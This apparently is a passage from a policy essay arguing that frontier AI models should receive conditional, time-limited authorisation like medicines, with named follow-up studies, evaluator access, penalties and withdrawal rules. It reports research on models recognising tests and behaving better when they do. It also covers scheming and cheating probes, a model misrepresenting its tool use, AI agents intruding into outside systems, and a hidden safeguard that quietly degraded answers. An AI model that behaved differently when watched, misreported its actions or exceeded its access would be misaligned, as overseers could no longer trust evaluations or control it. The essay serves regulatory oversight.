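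The authorisation would have to name the exact version of the model, its safeguards and how customers reach it, because one version can be released with different safeguards to different users. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. An authority could reasonably approve Fable 5 but refuse to let the public use Mythos 5, just as the CHMP can approve a drug for one use and reject it for another.

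The settings of the safeguards matter too. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. If Anthropic relaxed that setting, the product would be riskier even though the model had not changed.

The authorisation should list every safeguard that changes a model's answers, because some are hard to see from outside. *Grounded*, from the newsletter AI Central, describes a safeguard that made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests that looked like frontier model development, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. After complaints, it apologised and promised to make such substitutions visible. An outside evaluator who missed page 13 could have underestimated the model's capabilities.

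A rule for updates could work like this:

- If the developer only makes a safeguard stricter, the change takes effect at once and the developer reports it afterwards.
- If the developer trains the model further or gives it a new tool, such as a web browser, it must first show that the new version behaves no worse than the authorised one.
- If the developer loosens a safeguard or opens a restricted function to the public, or if the model becomes much better at something dangerous, the authority makes a new decision.

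Each updated model should be compared with the version that the authority originally assessed. Otherwise a developer could make a large change through twenty updates, each barely different from the one before.

### A minimum finding, and someone to make it

For Modela, the equivalent of a positive benefit-risk balance might be a finding that, with the stated safeguards and users, the benefits of immediate release outweigh both the known risks and the risk from missing evidence.

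The developer could present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Modela's might start with the risk that a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. The developer would then argue that its filters block such requests, that outside teams tried for a month to get around the filters and failed, and that its staff can detect and close a suspicious account within an hour. The authority can test each claim separately.

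The authority also has to decide what to compare the model with. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws that this method had revealed. This kind of argument is reasonable, since blocking one model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if a new model only has to be about as risky as those already on sale, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. The finding therefore needs an absolute limit on the most serious harms as well as a comparison.

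Regulators should also have options between approval and refusal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restricted access and hosted access as strategies for different levels of risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that if tests don't show a model to be acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The CHMP can similarly use its list of questions to ask for more information before it decides.

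The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree about who should make the finding. In July 2026 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with a mostly independent board, funded by the AI companies and backed by the US government. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the assessment could later become compulsory. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

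The European arrangement for medicines suggests a way to combine the two. A standards body could assess the evidence, as the CHMP does, and a public authority could make the legal decision, as the Commission does. The companies' money would still be a concern, but the companies could not approve their own products.

### Confirmatory studies with dates and pass marks

Lilly was already enrolling patients in Lartruvo's confirmatory trial when the Commission authorised the drug, and the trial's clear result let regulators decide the drug's future within months of the result. Translarna failed the main test in its confirmatory trials, but each time PTC could point to another analysis or another group of patients. An AI authorisation should name each study, require it to be under way before release, and set its due date and the result that counts as a pass.

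Modela's obligations might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Study | Due after release | Pass mark | If Modela fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of a random sample of 1 million customer tasks for serious unauthorised actions | 60 days | At most 3 per 100,000 tasks | No new customers until the developer has fixed the cause |
| Attempts by two outside teams to get around the cyber safeguards | 90 days | No method that works for many kinds of attack | The public loses access to the cyber functions |
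| Comparison of code from programmers randomly assigned to Modela or an older model | 6 months | No more serious security flaws with Modela | The authority reconsiders whether the benefits outweigh the risks |

Research at OpenAI suggests that a study like the one in the first row is feasible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to forecast a new model's behaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real replies in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

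Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But in the most rigorous test, on GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

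One forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real figure was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have seemed certain to pass before release and then clearly failed in use. A forecast can help an authority decide about release, but the authority would still need the study afterwards.

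Such studies are easier for AI than for medicines in two ways. Results can arrive much sooner, because a popular model may carry out a million tasks in a day, whereas Exemplib's trial takes three years. Comirnaty's trial could not keep a comparison group, but an AI developer can do so by giving a random share of customers the older model. Few customers would suffer much from using last year's model for another two months.

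### When a model can recognise a test

A clean test record does not rule out rare failures in an AI model. By the rule of three, a developer that sees no failures in *n* test runs can usually conclude that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to show that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. To have the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the developer would need to test about 30 million.

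The rule works only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use. Suppose Modela passes 100,000 tests without a failure, but it recognises 99% of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 1,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it takes a task to be real. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, or about 1 in 333, instead of 1 in 33,000. In general, if the model recognises a share *r* of the *n* tests, the bound is 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If it recognises all of them, no number of tests can give a bound on its behaviour in use.

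There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its earlier runs and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have done so during the task. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was treating the situation as an alignment test. They found such signs in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and in 1.2% of runs designed to reveal cheating. The figure for real conversations was 0.018%. The true share of tests that the model detects could be higher, since its reasoning may not mention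 every test it detects.

Experiments conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was in a test, then put it in situations that tempted it to misbehave. It misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising them.

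*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, inserting or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the model acted covertly. In a 2026 experiment on open-weight models, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, distinguishes recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it. It warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which one the researchers measured.

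*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

An authority should therefore accept the rule of three only when the developer can show that its tests resemble real use. Replaying real conversations helps a lot, as GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for genuine ones. Tasks that use tools are harder to replay because files and websites must respond to the model's actions. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those responses, and with the best version a third model could no longer distinguish the imitations from real responses.

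Replaying old conversations still shows only how a new model handles what people asked of an earlier one. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, few of those conversations will include requests for it. This is another reason to base the pass marks on real use after release.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside scientists could not get the individual records from Comirnaty's trial, but the CHMP at least received the company's data. With AI, the best evidence is customers' private conversations, which perhaps only the developer can see.

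Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested how well outsiders could forecast rates of misbehaviour without that access. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with the participants' consent. Their forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with AI agents than for the rest. Public data are therefore weakest for models that act on their own, which are the most likely to cause an accident like the Hugging Face incident.

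Evaluators could instead analyse a random sample of real use inside the developer's systems and take away only totals. The law would have to give them this right, because a developer can otherwise refuse. A California government report published in November 2026 proposes something similar, though the proposal is not law. According to UA.News' summary, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would have sufficient access to the models and would give the state their unredacted findings.

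Evaluators can only study data that the developer has kept. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy it says has real drawbacks with customers. Longer storage makes follow-up easier but puts more private information at risk. For a study due after 60 days, the developer could draw and grade a random sample each week and keep only that sample.

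The authority should choose the evaluators, since an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. It should also guarantee them enough time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could not reach a firm conclusion.

### Expiry, and the mismatch of timescales

A conditional authorisation for a medicine expires unless the Commission renews it, and the company bears the burden of proof throughout. The Commission could therefore revoke Ocaliva's authorisation without proof that the drug was ineffective.

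Anthropic's draft federal law puts the burden of proof on the government. It would require developers to test their models and accept regular outside reviews. But the government could block a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and only from certain causes, such as a cyberattack. It would also have to persuade a federal judge, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This power might stop an obvious disaster, but it would do little about a developer whose follow-up studies were late or inconclusive.

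The timetable for medicines would be too slow for AI. For cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation from 2017 to 2022, the median time until the last obligation fell due was about four years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of how capable models are. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change hands nearly 30 times before a four-year obligation fell due.

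Even the 30-day review before release could take up more than half of the seven weeks a model spends in the lead. A rolling review, like the one for Comirnaty, would reduce the delay because the authority could assess the safeguards and early test results while the developer was still training the model.

The first results should arrive within weeks of release, and the first renewal perhaps after three months. Later reviews could be less frequent if the results were good. Some questions, such as whether years of relying on Modela make programmers worse at spotting flaws themselves, will take longer to answer regardless of the law.

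A hospital that builds its appointment system on Modela may keep using it for years after better models appear, so the authorisation still needs an expiry date. If the developer releases Modela 2 after seven weeks, any unfinished study of Modela should carry over to the new version, unless the developer can show that the results no longer matter. Otherwise, a developer could avoid ever completing a study by releasing new models quickly enough.

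The expiry date must also have some effect while the developer and the regulator dispute renewal. Translarna stayed on sale through 18 months of negative opinions and re-examinations. For AI, a first negative opinion could immediately stop the developer from taking new customers, while existing customers kept access until the final decision. The EMA did something similar with Lartruvo when it advised against starting new patients on the drug.

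### Penalties that outweigh the gain from delay

A company that expects to lose its authorisation gains from every month of delay, and PTC's income from Translarna shows how large that gain can be.

Suppose Modela earns its developer €10 million a month in profit, and the developer suspects that a study will end sales. Delaying the study by six months would gain it €60 million. If it thinks the chance of being fined is one in four, the fine would have to exceed €240 million to make the delay unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million is far too low. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be high enough only for a company with annual turnover of more than €8 billion. Australia's government announced plans in November 2026 for a frontier AI regulator with "significant penalties". The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier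 AI* (2026) points out that the government has not said how large they would be.

Larger fines would help, and so would more certain ones. With medicines, each extension the CHMP grants makes it harder to fine a company for the original delay. An AI authorisation could avoid this by making the consequences automatic. If a required study were a week late, the developer couldn't take new customers, and if it were two months late, the authorisation would end.

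The authority could also refuse to assess the developer's next model until the overdue study arrives. This may be the strongest penalty available, because a two-month wait may put the developer behind its rivals. But it could also delay a model that is safer than the one already on sale. An exception for safety improvements would partly solve this problem.

The US government has already tied the sale of a model to commitments by its developer. When it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This sanction is powerful,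 but the reported commitments include no named study, due date or pass mark, so it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had kept them.

### A workable withdrawal

#### Hosted models

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use the models over the internet, so the developer can switch a model off for everyone.

The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly an AI model can be withdrawn. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it removed both models for everyone. AI Central reports that requests to both were failing by 9:59 pm. The withdrawal took less than five hours, compared with six months for Lartruvo, the fastest of the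 four medicine cases.

Speed alone is not enough. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company thought that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not judge who was right without published reasons. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" because European customers had lost access through a decision their governments had no part in.

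Anthropic's draft law would require the government to get a judge's order before withdrawing a model. California's proposal would let officials halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then go to court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. California's approach is better in an emergency, because an AI agent can do great damage while lawyers prepare for a hearing, but when a model has missed a pass mark there is usually time to hold the hearing first. A court order kept Ocaliva on the market for an extra twelve weeks, and a similar delay would matter less for a model that writes insecure code than for one that attacks hospitals.

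Customers also need another model to switch to. Anthropic directed Fable 5's users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Modela's authorisation could require the developer to keep an approved older version available, so that a hospital doesn't suddenly lose its appointment system.

#### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards. If a study fails two months later, the developer can stop offering the download but can't delete the copies people already have. A medicine is easier to recall because patients run out of pills and need a new supply.

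Conditional authorisation therefore doesn't work for published weights, since the authority can't enforce the condition. The authority could allow only hosted access at first and let the developer publish the weights after the studies have confirmed that the model is safe enough. This would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and it wouldn't bind developers in countries without such a rule. Epoch AI finds that, on its index, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An authority that restricts a dangerous ability in hosted models may have only about four months before a similar ability is available without restrictions.

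### Permission for internal use and testing

Requiring approval only before release would not cover internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face incident, which take place when the developer knows least about its model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else does, and that there seemed to be no rules for this. Employees may also use an internal model with more access and fewer safeguards than any customer would get.

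Internal use is also harder to observe. When a product on sale goes wrong, customers complain and journalists investigate, but a company can keep an internal failure to itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, where companies must send the FDA detailed plans and results before and during their trials. The case for early oversight is in one way stronger for AI, because people who join a drug trial have agreed to take a risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

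Before letting the model act on its own with network access, Modela's developer could file a plan describing how it would isolate the test, who would monitor the test and how they could stop it. Developers run too many tests for the authority to examine each one, so it might give general permission for routine tests and review only the most dangerous ones individually. The developer should report a serious incident within days. Australia's planned rules include security controls during development and rapid notification of incidents. On the day it announced them, the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, and it called the disclosure of that incident inadequate.

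### Release now or wait?

A simple calculation shows how these requirements affect the decision to release a model before the evidence is complete. It is an invented simplification, and no regulator uses it. Releasing now is better than waiting for the confirmatory result if

*pBT* > (1 − *p*)(*H*(*T* + *d*) + *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the product is good, *B* its monthly benefit if it is good and *H* its monthly harm if it is bad. *T* is the number of months until the confirmatory result, and *d* the further months it takes to remove a bad product. *L* is any irreversible harm on top of the monthly harm.

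The left side is the expected benefit of early release. If the product is good, people benefit from it *T* months sooner. The right side is the expected harm. If the product is bad, it does harm until the result arrives and then for as long as the authority takes to remove it, and it may also do irreversible harm.

Suppose Modela has an 80% chance of being good, with a monthly benefit of 10 and a monthly harm of 5 in the same units. The study takes 12 months.

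| Case | *d* | *L* | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick removal, no irreversible harm | 6 months | 0 | 96 | 18 | Release now |
| Quick removal, large irreversible harm | 6 months | 500 | 96 | 118 | Wait |
| Very slow removal, no irreversible harm | 110 months | 0 | 96 | 122 | Wait |

In the first row, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96 and the expected harm is 0.2 × 5 × 18 = 18. Early release would still be better if the chance that Modela is good were only 45%. The odds are the same in the other two rows, and only the consequences of being wrong change.

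A delay of six months is about how long it took to remove Lartruvo after its trial failed, and 110 months is slightly less than the time Translarna stayed on sale after its first confirmatory trial failed. If there is no irreversible harm, the answer changes when removal takes more than 84 months. If removal takes six months, the answer changes when the irreversible harm exceeds 390. For published weights, the removal delay *d* has no fixed limit, because people can keep using their copies indefinitely.

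The calculation treats the benefit as constant, but a model's advantage may last only until a rival overtakes it. If Modela offers 10 a month for two months and then nothing that customers couldn't get elsewhere, the expected benefit falls from 96 to 16. That is less than the expected harm, which is 18 even with quick removal. The harm may also last longer than the benefit, since a stolen or misused model stays dangerous after better models appear.

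It also makes slow studies look attractive. If the study takes 48 months instead of 12, the expected benefit rises to 384 and the expected harm only to 54, because people appear to gain four years of early access. The EMA's estimates of the time patients gain from conditional authorisation have the same flaw. Before doing this calculation, an authority should decide how quickly the developer can complete the study, and hold the developer to that deadline.

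The estimate of *p* is uncertain because it comes largely from tests that the model may recognise, and nobody can estimate *L* well for a kind of accident that has never happened. The calculation also assumes that the study produces a clear and correct result, which Ocaliva's did not. It adds up benefits and harms without accounting for who receives them, although Modela's customers would get most of the benefit and the victims of a cyberattack might get none.

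It also doesn't include a limited release. If the developer first offers Modela to a tenth of its customers, it might still collect enough data for the study while exposing far fewer people to a bad model. This helps most when the harm grows with the number of users, and much less when a single user could cause a disaster.
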